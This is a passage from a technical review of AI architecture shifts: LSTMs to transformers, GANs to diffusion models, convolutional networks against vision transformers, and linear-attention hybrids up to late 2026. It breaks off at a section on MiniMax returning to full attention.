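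A transformer layer computes this weighted average several times in parallel with different matrices, then runs each position separately through a small ordinary network. The transformer also adds a pattern of sines and cosines to each word's vector to mark its position, because a weighted average ignores word order. In the decoder, the software sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so the network can't use the word it is supposed to predict or any word after it.

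Within a layer, a transformer can compute the result at each position without first computing the result at any other. It still generates a translation one word at a time, because each new word depends on the words already chosen. But during training the computer already has the correct translation, so it can process all the positions at once.

### Comparing the two on 1,000 words

Vaswani and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer by the number of words *n* and the vector length *d*. With 1,000 words and vectors of 1,024 numbers, a size that both GNMT and the larger transformer used, the comparison comes out as follows:

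| For one layer | Recurrent | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that must run in order | 1,000 | A small fixed number |
| Main operations | *n*·*d*² ≈ 1.05 billion | *n*²·*d* ≈ 1.02 billion |
| Longest path between two words | About 1,000 steps | 1 step |

For a 1,000-word text, attention and recurrence need almost the same number of operations, so the transformer's advantage at that length is that its operations can run in parallel. Attention needs about 34 times fewer operations than recurrence for a 30-word sentence, and about ten times more for a 10,000-word document. These counts leave out constant factors and the transformer's other matrices.

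Developers can keep a GPU busier by training a recurrent network on many texts at once, but memory limits how many long texts fit. In *Benchmarking TPU, GPU, and CPU Platforms for Deep Learning*, Wang, Wei and Brooks (2019) found that basic recurrent networks used less than 9 percent of peak speed on an Nvidia V100 GPU and less than 26 percent on a TPU, Google's own chip for neural networks. An ordinary processor, which is far slower, reached up to 46 percent of its own peak. They attributed the low figures partly to the dependence between steps, but noted that more advanced code might improve them.

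Better code has narrowed the gap in training speed. Pöppel and colleagues wrote optimised LSTM software and compared several versions with a transformer on eight H100 GPUs. The transformer, with 162 million weights, trained on 15 billion tokens in 2.9 hours, while LSTMs with 164 to 190 million weights took 4.5 to 10.8 hours. The transformer also predicted text better, with a perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the average loss) of 17.9, compared with 21.9 to 25.8 for the LSTMs.

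The short path between words seems to help too. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones, where the models had more preceding text to use.

Developers who switched to transformers also gave up an ability that translation scores did not measure. A recurrent network can update a fact at every step, such as whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones. When Pöppel and colleagues trained networks on this task and tested them on longer sequences, the LSTM was always right and the transformer was right 52 percent of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

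### The 2017 results

Vaswani and colleagues trained on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The smaller "base" transformer took 12 hours and the "big" one 3.5 days. They tested both on translation from English into German and French:

| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | Operations, German | Operations, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, one model | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
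| GNMT, several models combined | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional network | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

In translation into German, the base transformer beat a single GNMT model by 2.7 points with about a seventh of the computation. But in translation into French, the base model scored below GNMT. The big model's French score is 41.8 in the paper's table but 41.0 in its text. Both figures are higher than any other single model's score, but 41.0 is slightly below the score of the combined GNMT models. ConvS2S can also process all positions at once, but it needs a stack of layers to connect distant words.

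Vaswani and colleagues estimated the operation counts by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of GPU, so the figures reflect each system's hardware use more than the amount of arithmetic it did.

Part of the improvement came from the training recipe. Chen, Firat and colleagues gave an LSTM system several techniques that had arrived with the transformer, such as rescaling the values inside each layer to keep training stable (*The Best of Both Worlds*, 2018). By their way of calculating BLEU, the improved LSTM scored 41.00 in French and 28.49 in German, while the big transformer scored 40.73 and 27.94. The two took about as long to train, but the LSTM used 32 GPUs and the transformer 16. Systems that mixed the two designs did better than either, scoring up to 41.67 in French and 28.84 in German.

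### How the transformer spread

Translation researchers switched quickly anyway. According to *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), virtually all systems in the 2018 news translation contest at WMT, an annual conference, used the transformer. The transformer ran on GPUs that researchers already had, the kind of advantage Hooker calls the hardware lottery, and Vaswani and colleagues had released their code. According to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), the organisers of an industry speed test kept one recurrent network, GNMT, in their suite even though the transformer was more accurate, because recurrent networks still had many other uses.

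Language models gave developers another reason to switch. In June 2018 OpenAI introduced GPT, a transformer that it pretrained and then trained on particular tasks. Google followed in October with BERT, which learned to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. Pretraining needs no labels, so developers had far more text than they could process, and this made an architecture that trained faster more valuable. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, in 2020. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes later models, including Gopher in 2021, with 280 billion weights, and PaLM in 2022, with 540 billion.

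Established products changed more slowly. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, reported what Google used its TPUs for:

| Share of TPU use | July 2016 | April 2019 | February 2020 | October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of work counted | Running models | Training and running | Running models | Training |
| Recurrent networks | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Transformers | none listed | 21% | 28% | 57% |

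The columns count different work on different generations of chip, so the fall from 29 to 2 percent exaggerates the speed of the change. The two columns for running models are more comparable, and in those, recurrent networks had the same share in February 2020 as in 2016. Engineers apparently kept running old models for years after they began building new ones with transformers.

Google Translate went through a mixed stage. In June 2020, Caswell and Liang announced in *Recent Advances in Google Translate* that Google had replaced GNMT with a model that combined a transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder. Google's research suggested that most of the transformer's quality gain came from the encoder, and the recurrent decoder was much faster at translating. Both kinds of decoder have to produce a translation one word at a time, so the transformer loses its main speed advantage at this step.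 For each new word, a recurrent decoder updates a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer decoder has to go back over all the words so far.

### An advantage that grows with scale

Researchers compare methods by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the computation needed to match an old one. If an LSTM reaches a certain loss with computation *C*, and a transformer reaches the same loss with *C*/*f*, the gain is *f*. Estimates usually treat *f* as a constant. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether it changes with *C*.

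They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, using web text in passages of 128 tokens. The LSTMs had a single layer, which did better than two at these sizes. They tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each design, trying eight values at each of eleven model sizes. They also built a "retro" transformer with older components, to separate the effect of the original switch from the effect of later refinements. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs.

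For each design, the group took the best loss at each level of computation and fitted the curve

*L* = 1.9 + *A*·*C*^(−α).

Here 1.9 is the estimated irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have, and α measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls as computation grows. α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the transformer's loss equal to the LSTM's shows that the gain grows in proportion to *C* to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation therefore nearly doubles the gain.

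The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the irreducible level, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's advantage at about 77 times for the computing budgets of 2017, and at 352 times for those of 2023, assuming that developers still divided their budgets as they had in 2020.

The second change whose value depends on scale was in how developers divide computation between model size and the amount of training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had advised them to spend most of any extra computation on larger models. In 2022 a DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla after its model, found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Using published formulas, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this change produced a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets.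 Everything else they considered contributes a further factor of about 2.6, bringing the total gain to about 3,360-fold. Because these gains multiply, they compare their logarithms. By that measure, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the reconstructed gain, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88 percent.

The largest figures are extrapolations from models with fewer than 30 million weights to compute budgets perhaps 100,000 times larger than any in the experiments, so a small error in the slope changes them greatly. When the group changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the curve fixed at a measured point, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The error signal in their LSTMs travelled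 back only 32 tokens at a time, which may have hurt their performance. But the passages were only 128 tokens long, which gave the transformers little chance to benefit from long texts.

The 77-fold gain is compatible with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose LSTM matched the transformer in 2018, because the two studies tested different LSTMs on different tasks. Chen and colleagues' LSTM had attention between its encoder and decoder and translated single sentences, while Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM to predict web text. The 77-fold figure therefore probably overstates the transformer's lead over the best recurrent systems of its day. It also counts only the amount of arithmetic, which leaves out the transformer's advantage in how fast a GPU can do that arithmetic.

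### What a small test can miss

Results from small experiments don't always carry over to large ones. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) encourage small laboratories by arguing that efficiency gains usually hold across scales, so industry can directly apply methods developed on cheap hardware. Gundlach and colleagues agree for most changes. The modern and retro transformers had nearly the same exponent, so the refinements that separate them were worth about as much at every size tested. The exception was the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the largest gain in the study. Anyone who measured it only at the smallest scale would have found a gain of about a factor of eight, and would have had no reason to expect one in the hundreds. If we extend the fitted curves down to about 10¹³ operations, well below the measured range, the advantage disappears.

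A small test can hide a disadvantage in the same way. If someone proposed the plain LSTM as a replacement for the transformer today, a small trial might suggest that it needs eight times as much computation, when a leading model could need several hundred times as much. Some methods that help at small scale make no difference at large scale. Saphra and colleagues recall that in the 2000s, translation researchers improved systems that had little training data by adding knowledge of grammar. Google tested the promising methods at full scale, but its system remained a table of phrases until neural networks replaced it.

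This makes any new design expensive to judge, including one that developers might adopt because it is safer. A trial at one size gives a single ratio. Trials at several sizes also show whether the ratio is growing or shrinking, but the range from 485 to 35,860 shows how uncertain a long extrapolation can be. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might lower performance at small scales and raise it at large ones, and that only developers with large budgets could discover such methods. The transformer did not face this problem in 2017, because it was already ahead on a single machine with eight GPUs.

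## From adversarial networks to diffusion models in image generation

In early 2021 the best image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce an image in a single pass through a neural network. Over the next two years or so, leading developers switched to diffusion models, which at first needed hundreds of passes. The developers changed the training objective but kept their GPUs, their software and much of the network. Scientist AI, a design proposed as safer than today's agents, would also mainly change the training objective.

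### Two networks in a contest

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared their method to a contest between counterfeiters and the police. The generator *G* is a network that turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image. The discriminator *D* is a network that takes an image *x* and estimates the probability that it came from the training data. Both train on the same quantity, in opposite directions:

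min over *G*, max over *D*: E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))].

E is an average over real images in the left term and over generated images in the right term. Training adjusts *D* to raise the total by giving real images high probabilities and generated ones low probabilities. It adjusts *G* to lower the total. The generator's error signal passes back through the discriminator, so nobody has to define what makes an image realistic.

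For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs *p*(real) / (*p*(real) + *p*(generated)), where the two *p*'s are how likely the image is among real images and among generated ones. If an image is three times as likely among real images, the output is 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the contest has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of real images exactly and the discriminator always outputs ½. But they assumed that training can change the generator's distribution directly and that the discriminator reaches its best answer at every stage. In their experiments, training instead adjusted the networks' weights, alternating one step for each network.

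Developers therefore had to keep the two networks at a similar level. Suppose the discriminator is far ahead and gives a fake a 0.01 probability of being real. As the discriminator's raw score for that fake (the number it converts into a probability) rises, log(1 − *D*) changes at a rate of only 0.01, so the generator has almost nothing to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues avoided this by training the generator to raise log *D*, which changes at a rate of 0.99.

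The opposite problem, mode collapse, was harder to fix. *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017) describes a typical cycle in which the generator produces only one kind of image, the discriminator learns to reject that kind, and the generator switches to another. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues trace this to the discriminator judging each image separately, which lets the generator do well by moving all its fakes just past the same boundary. They report a test with 1,000 kinds of image, each combining three handwritten digits. DCGAN, a GAN from 2015, produced 99 of them, and the much later StyleGAN2 produced 940.

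Larger GANs remained unstable. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced BigGAN, the leading GAN on ImageNet, found that the instability came from the interaction between the networks. The BigGAN team could not prevent training from eventually collapsing, but they got better images by loosening the constraints on training and letting it collapse late, when the model was already good.

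### Learning to remove noise

Diffusion replaces the contest with a prediction task that has a known answer. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, introduced, the computer takes a training image *x₀* and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

*xₜ* = √*ᾱₜ* · *x₀* + √(1 − *ᾱₜ*) · *ε*.

The step number *t* runs from 1 to 1,000, and *ᾱₜ* falls from almost 1 to almost 0. At the last step the original pixels are multiplied by about 0.006, so the result is practically pure noise. The formula gives the noisy image at any step without computing the earlier ones.

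In training, the computer picks an image, a step and some noise at random, mixes them, and gives the network the noisy image and the step number. The network has to predict the noise. Its loss is

*L* = E[‖*ε* − *ε_θ*(*xₜ*, *t*)‖²],

where *ε_θ* is the prediction of a network with weights *θ*, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared errors over all pixels. For example, take a pixel with value 0.5, noise of −1 and *ᾱₜ* = 0.64. The noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. If the network predicts noise of −0.8, this pixel adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the loss.

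To make a new image, the computer starts with pure noise and works backwards from step 1,000:

*xₜ₋₁* = (*xₜ* − (1 − *αₜ*)/√(1 − *ᾱₜ*) · *ε_θ*(*xₜ*, *t*)) / √*αₜ* + *σₜz*.

Here *αₜ* is *ᾱₜ* divided by its value one step earlier. Each step subtracts a small part of the predicted noise and rescales the result. Every step except the last then adds a little fresh noise *z*, scaled by *σₜ*. The process needs many steps because pure noise could have come from countless images, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is close to their average, which is blurry. Once the early steps have fixed a rough layout, fewer images are possible, so later predictions can be sharper.

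Ho and colleagues derived their loss from a bound on the probability that the model assigns to the training data, then simplified it by dropping the weights that the bound gives to different steps. The simplified loss puts less emphasis on images with hardly any noise. They measured the effect with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the standard score for generated images, where lower is better. FID runs real and generated images through an image classifier and compares the averages and spread of its internal measurements. With a single measurement, FID would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If real images had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones had 5 and 1, the FID would be 1 because the generated images varied too little. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the simplified loss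 improved FID from 13.51 to 3.17, slightly better than the 3.26 of the best comparable GAN.

The new objective avoids both of the GAN's main problems. The target does not shift during training, because it is noise that the computer generated. Every training image also contributes to the loss, so a network that fails to learn some kinds of image has a higher loss.

### The 2021 comparison

GANs still had the best scores on larger and more varied images. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), of OpenAI, suspected that this was because researchers had spent years refining the networks inside GANs, and because GANs could trade variety for more convincing individual images. They set out to give diffusion models both advantages. They adopted BigGAN's components for enlarging and shrinking images inside the network, and used more attention.

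"Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" introduced classifier guidance, a way to give up some variety in exchange for quality. The method uses a separate classifier trained on noisy images. At each step of generation, it calculates how to change the image so that the classifier would consider the desired label, such as "corgi", more likely, and moves the image slightly in that direction. A single number controls how large these changes are.

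The table gives FID on ImageNet for their guided model and BigGAN-deep, the improved version of BigGAN:

| Image size | BigGAN-deep, 1 pass | Diffusion, 25 passes | Diffusion, 250 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 6.02 | 5.98 | 2.97 |
| 256 × 256 | 6.95 | 5.44 | 4.59 |
| 512 × 512 | 8.43 | 8.41 | 7.72 |

Diffusion's lead was narrow at the smallest size, where another GAN, LOGAN, had reached 3.36. Its advantage in variety was clearer. Recall, the share of real images that resemble something the model produces, was 0.52 for diffusion and 0.28 for BigGAN-deep at 256 × 256. Unlike BigGAN-deep's samples, the diffusion samples included single flamingos and a tench with nobody holding it. BigGAN-deep had slightly higher precision, the share of generated images that look real, at 0.87 to diffusion's 0.82.

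At this size, the diffusion model needed guidance to beat the GAN. Without it, the model's FID was 10.94, much worse than the GAN's, and with guidance ten times as strong, its FID was 9.11 and its recall only 0.32. Training also took a lot of compute. The model in the table took 962 V100 GPU-days, while Dhariwal and Nichol estimated 128 to 256 for BigGAN-deep. But a two-stage version, which made small images and then enlarged them, reached an FID of 4.93 after only 126 GPU-days, so diffusion could beat the GAN without using more compute for training.

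### Why developers accepted a slower method

Even the fast setting needed 25 times as many passes as a GAN, and each step ran the classifier too. Dhariwal and Nichol named slow generation as a limitation of their method. Developers probably accepted the slowness in exchange for better training. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), a review, describes the diffusion objective as more stable and scalable than adversarial training. A GAN that collapses can waste weeks of computation, whereas slow generation makes the user wait some seconds per image. People seem willing to wait, since *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (Martindale, 2026) reports a time of under 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card as a strength of the new model.

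Developers could also reduce the computation needed to generate an image after training. A sampling method called DDIM left out the fresh noise, so the same trained network could take fewer, larger steps. Dhariwal and Nichol used it for their 25-pass results. In 2022, latent diffusion moved the process into a compressed version of the image. A 256-by-256-pixel image becomes a 32-by-32 grid, with 64 times fewer positions to process, and a separate network turns the finished grid back into pixels. Other groups used distillation, in which a new network learns to reach in one step a result that takes the original several. More recent methods train a one-step model from scratch. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes one such method, MeanFlow, which learns the average direction from noise to image so that one large step can replace many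 small ones.

Some of the fastest diffusion models brought back the GAN objective as one component of their training. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), developers combine an adversarial loss with diffusion training to get generators that produce an image in one step.

### GANs catch up

Diffusion models pulled ahead partly because GANs were neglected. Huang and colleagues point out that leading GANs still used networks resembling DCGAN's, while diffusion researchers adopted each improvement in network design. GAN developers were cautious about changing their networks because a small change could make training diverge. Huang and colleagues changed the loss so that the discriminator compares each fake with a real image, and added penalties that keep its output from changing too sharply when either image changes slightly. This made training stable enough for them to modernise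 the network.

They tested each change on photographs of faces. StyleGAN2 had an FID of 7.52, which rose to 12.46 when they removed its special tricks. The new loss lowered it to 11.65, and the modern network lowered it further to 7.05. Most of the recovery therefore came from network design, where the GAN's reputation for instability had slowed progress. After full training, their model scored 2.75 on faces, compared with 4.98 for a latent diffusion model that used 200 passes. They did not test it on large ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

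Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, went further and built a GAN from diffusion's compressed images and a transformer. Simply enlarging it made training diverge, whereas developers can enlarge a diffusion transformer without changing its settings. Their solution was to cut the learning rate in proportion to the network's width. The same group improved the design in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026), which also compares it with other methods on ImageNet at 256 × 256. With the 2021 result added, the scores are:

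| Method | Passes per image | FID |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 1 | 6.95 |
| Guided diffusion, 2021 | 250 | 4.59 |
| Best one-step diffusion-type model | 1 | 1.72 |
| New GAN, 2026 | 1 | 1.56 |
| Best many-step diffusion model | 500 | 1.13 |

The new GAN easily beats the diffusion model that displaced GANs, and does so in one pass, but it is still behind the best many-step model. A low FID on 1,000 labelled categories is also weak evidence of how well a model makes images from detailed written requests. Huang and colleagues note that some GANs lower their FID by using a classifier trained on ImageNet inside the discriminator, without making images that look any better to people. It is too early to call the field's reliance on diffusion models harmful lock-in, because nobody has shown that a GAN would beat today's leading systems at their main task.

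In 2025 and 2026, diffusion's serious competition came from autoregressive transformers, which produce an image one token at a time, as a language model produces text. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) divides current text-to-image systems into these and diffusion transformers, such as FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. Nvidia released an autoregressive model in November 2026, though Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*, notes that most widely used open-weight image models still rely on diffusion. *Qwen-Image-HD* (2026) combines the two approaches by generating a large picture tile by tile. GANs are still used for some specialised tasks where speed matters or data is scarce. For example, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) applies Huang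 and colleagues' design to images of embryos.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Convolutional networks had dominated image recognition since AlexNet, and they caught up with a newer rival, the vision transformer, while many people were still using them. The vision transformer, introduced in 2020, cuts an image into square patches and applies attention to them as if they were words. Unlike a convolutional network, it has no built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together, so it has to learn this from data. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) recounts the original result, in which the transformer did worse than a convolutional network when both had little pretraining data but overtook it as the data grew.

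Many researchers concluded that transformers scaled better than convolutional networks, but Smith, Brock and colleagues found little evidence for this in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). Many studies had compared new transformers with the original ResNet, a convolutional design from 2016, and the strongest transformers had been trained with far more computation than any convolutional network. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had already shown that a convolutional network could compete with transformers if it combined design improvements from the previous decade.

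Smith and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, took an existing convolutional design called NFNet and changed only simple settings such as the learning rate. They pretrained it on about 4 billion labelled images, trained it further on ImageNet, and compared it with published results for transformers pretrained on a similar collection:

| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Pretraining, TPU v4 core-hours |
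|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

With one more training technique, NFNet reached 90.4 percent. The comparison covers only one task, the times for the transformers are estimates, and NFNet had an advantage because its designers had optimised it for this chip. Even so, the comparison undermines the belief that convolution had reached its limit. It also shows that a new design's early lead can be misleading, because the new design is often trained with more data, more computation and better methods, all of which researchers can also use to train the old one. The improved LSTM translation system of 2018 had caught up with the transformer in the same way.

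Developers still moved to transformers, even though convolutional networks were just as accurate. Smith and colleagues suggest that one practical reason is that developers can use similar components for images and text. A laboratory that already builds language models saves work by using the same architecture for vision.

By 2026 the method of pretraining often mattered more than the architecture. *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) compares networks that label every pixel of an outdoor scene. A vision transformer with 840 million weights, pretrained without labels using DINOv3, scored 74.68 percent. A transformer with 3 billion weights, pretrained with labels, scored 66.05 percent. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained by distillation from a DINOv3 model, scored 70.40 percent. Researchers still use both designs, and *Effects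 of model architecture and learning strategies on deep learning-based recognition* (2026) compares them on microscope images of sewage sludge. Convolutional networks remain competitive in such work partly because they can learn from larger transformers.

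## Alternatives that have not displaced the transformer

Since 2017 researchers have also proposed architectures that depart much further from the standard ones. Capsule networks attracted a lot of interest, but leading developers never adopted them. Linear-attention and state-space models, designed to process long texts with less computation, have done better. By September 2026 five of eleven leading open-weight models contained linear-attention layers, though all five also kept some of the standard attention that these layers were meant to replace.

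### Capsule networks

Capsules were an alternative to convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision at the time. A convolutional network can detect a nose and a mouth without keeping good track of how they fit together, and it may not recognise a rotated object. Hooker describes capsules as an attempt to fix both weaknesses.

A capsule is a small group of neurons that outputs a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that some part is present, and its direction represents properties such as the part's position and angle. In the design of Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, each capsule *i* makes a prediction *ûᵢⱼ* of the output of every capsule *j* in the next layer. The network then repeats four operations a few times to decide how much weight *cᵢⱼ* each prediction gets:

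1. *cᵢⱼ* = softmax(*bᵢⱼ*), so that the weights of each capsule *i* add up to 1
2. *sⱼ* = Σ *cᵢⱼ* · *ûᵢⱼ*, the weighted sum of the predictions for capsule *j*
3. *vⱼ* = squash(*sⱼ*), which shrinks the vector to a length below 1
4. *bᵢⱼ* increases by *ûᵢⱼ* · *vⱼ*, the agreement between prediction and result

Suppose a nose capsule can send its output to a face capsule or a house capsule. The scores *b* start at zero, so each destination gets a weight of 0.5. If the agreement is 1 for the face and 0 for the house, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27, then 0.88 and 0.12 after another round with the same agreement. Nose and mouth capsules that predict the same face reinforce each other. If the nose is in the wrong place, its capsule predicts a different face and loses influence.

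When Paul Barham and Michael Isard, two researchers at Google, worked on capsules, they found that their tools were badly suited to routing by agreement. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), they complained that engineers kept speeding up five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to try. Fast code for a GPU or TPU consists of a small set of routines called kernels (unrelated to kernel methods). Specialists have tuned these by hand for common operations, such as matrix multiplication and ordinary convolution, but not for routing by agreement.

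A researcher with an unusual operation can use a compiler to generate a routine for it. Barham and Isard tried this on an ordinary convolution, and after an hour's search the result was eight times slower than the good routines that already existed. One tool beat a hand-tuned routine after about 17 minutes, but a whole network needs many routines. The best practical way to run capsules was to assemble them from standard operations, which required so much copying and rearranging that the chip moved about a hundred times more data than the calculation needed.

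The problem also perpetuates itself. Barham and Isard describe a programmer who wants to label the dimensions of a table "height" and "colour" instead of remembering their order. This is hard for language designers to offer because the fast routines depend on a fixed order, and the people who write the routines have little reason to support labels that no popular language uses. David, writing about typewriters, called this technical interrelatedness. It explains why few people were able to experiment with capsules at scale. The measurements concern speed, not accuracy, so they don't show whether capsules would have beaten convolutional networks on equal terms.

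### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention avoids this problem because it consists mostly of matrix multiplication. It is designed to reduce the computation and memory needed for long texts. When a transformer generates a token, it compares the new query with the key of every earlier token, so the computer has to store a key and a value for each one. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text, and the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

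Both costs come from the softmax, which needs all the scores for a query before it can turn any of them into a weight. Without the softmax, the output at position *t* is Σ (*qₜ*·*kₛ*) *vₛ*, summed over all positions *s* up to *t*. The query is the same in every term, so we can add up everything else first:

*Sₜ* = Σ *vₛkₛᵀ*, and the output is *Sₜqₜ*.

Here *vₛkₛᵀ* is a table in which each entry is a number from the value multiplied by a number from the key. When a new token arrives, the computer adds *vₜkₜᵀ* to a running sum of these tables and can then discard the key and the value. If the vectors have 128 entries, the sum has 16,384 numbers however long the text is. A transformer stores 256 numbers per token for the same calculation, or 25.6 million after 100,000 tokens. Doubling the length of the text doubles the computation in linear attention and quadruples the number of comparisons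 in a transformer.

Most versions also let old information fade. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the rule for one of them, Lightning Attention, as

*Sₜ* = γ*Sₜ₋₁* + *vₜkₜᵀ*,

with a fixed γ between 0 and 1. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, came from a different starting point. It is a state-space model, a type of equation that engineers use to describe systems whose condition changes over time. Its later version, Mamba-2, has nearly the same rule as Lightning Attention, except that γ depends on the current token, so the network can learn when to forget.

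These networks are recurrent, but they avoid the LSTM's main handicap in training, which is having to process tokens one at a time. Their update contains no tanh, so simple algebra can merge consecutive steps. Two steps of the rule above give *S₂* = γ²*S₀* + γ*v₁k₁ᵀ* + *v₂k₂ᵀ*, and a GPU can calculate a whole block of tokens this way at once.

### What the fixed memory loses

The drawback is that recall is no longer always exact. Suppose each key is a pair of numbers and each value is a single number. We store 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under (0, 1). The query (1, 0) returns exactly 5, because the two keys are at right angles and don't interfere. But when keys have only two numbers, at most two of them can be at right angles to each other. If we now store 10 under (0.6, 0.8), the query (1, 0) returns 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 11. A transformer would still hold the three values separately, and its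 softmax could put nearly all the weight on the right one.

Gated DeltaNet, a design that Alibaba uses in its Qwen models, reduces the error by checking the table before writing to it. In the example, the table already returns 5.4 for the third key, so the network adds only the missing 4.6. The third key then returns exactly 10, but the first returns 7.76 instead of 5. A table for 128-entry keys has room for only 128 keys at right angles, but a long document can contain thousands of names and numbers. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) says that individual past tokens are no longer directly retrievable. This can be a serious problem for an agent that has to copy a file name correctly from 50,000 tokens earlier.

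### Hybrids in late 2026

Developers have responded by mixing the two kinds of layer. Most layers keep only a summary of the text, which takes less computation, and a few keep every token so that the model can look up details. In 2024 a model called Jamba used about seven Mamba layers for each attention layer.

Tan and colleagues list the designs of eleven open-weight models that ranked near the top of the Artificial Analysis index on 22 September 2026. Some of these models reduce computation by limiting which tokens attention uses. Sliding-window attention covers only the most recent tokens. Sparse attention keeps a record of the whole text, but each query uses only a selection from it.

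| Model | Weights | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 3 linear for each attention layer |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 2.4 trillion | 3 linear for each full-attention layer |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 3 linear for each full-attention layer |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 176 billion | 3 linear for each sparse layer |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 34 linear, 11 sparse |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 60 sliding-window, 10 full |
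| MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion | 57 sparse, 3 full |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Two kinds of compressed attention |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | Compressed attention and sliding windows |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion | Sparse throughout |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | Full attention throughout |

The first five have linear-attention layers. None of the eleven relies on a fixed-size memory alone. A hybrid with three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer needs about a quarter of a full-attention model's cache and several times less computation on long texts. But its cache still grows with the text, and the number of comparisons in its full-attention layers still grows with the square of the text's length.

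The same survey lists 27 model releases from January to September 2026 whose design is public, and classes 17 of them as hybrids. The 17 include models that mix full and sliding-window attention, which an ordinary transformer can also do. Only nine have linear-attention layers, and six of those are Qwen models. Tan and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and they chose which models to include, so the list is better evidence of which designs exist than of how common they are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their strongest models.

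### MiniMax goes back to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax adopted linear attention early and then dropped it. Its MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, had seven Lightning Attention layers for each layer of ordinary attention, as did its reasoning model M1, released in June. In October it released M2, which has 230 billion weights and uses full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, the company's head of pretraining, answered questions about the change in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

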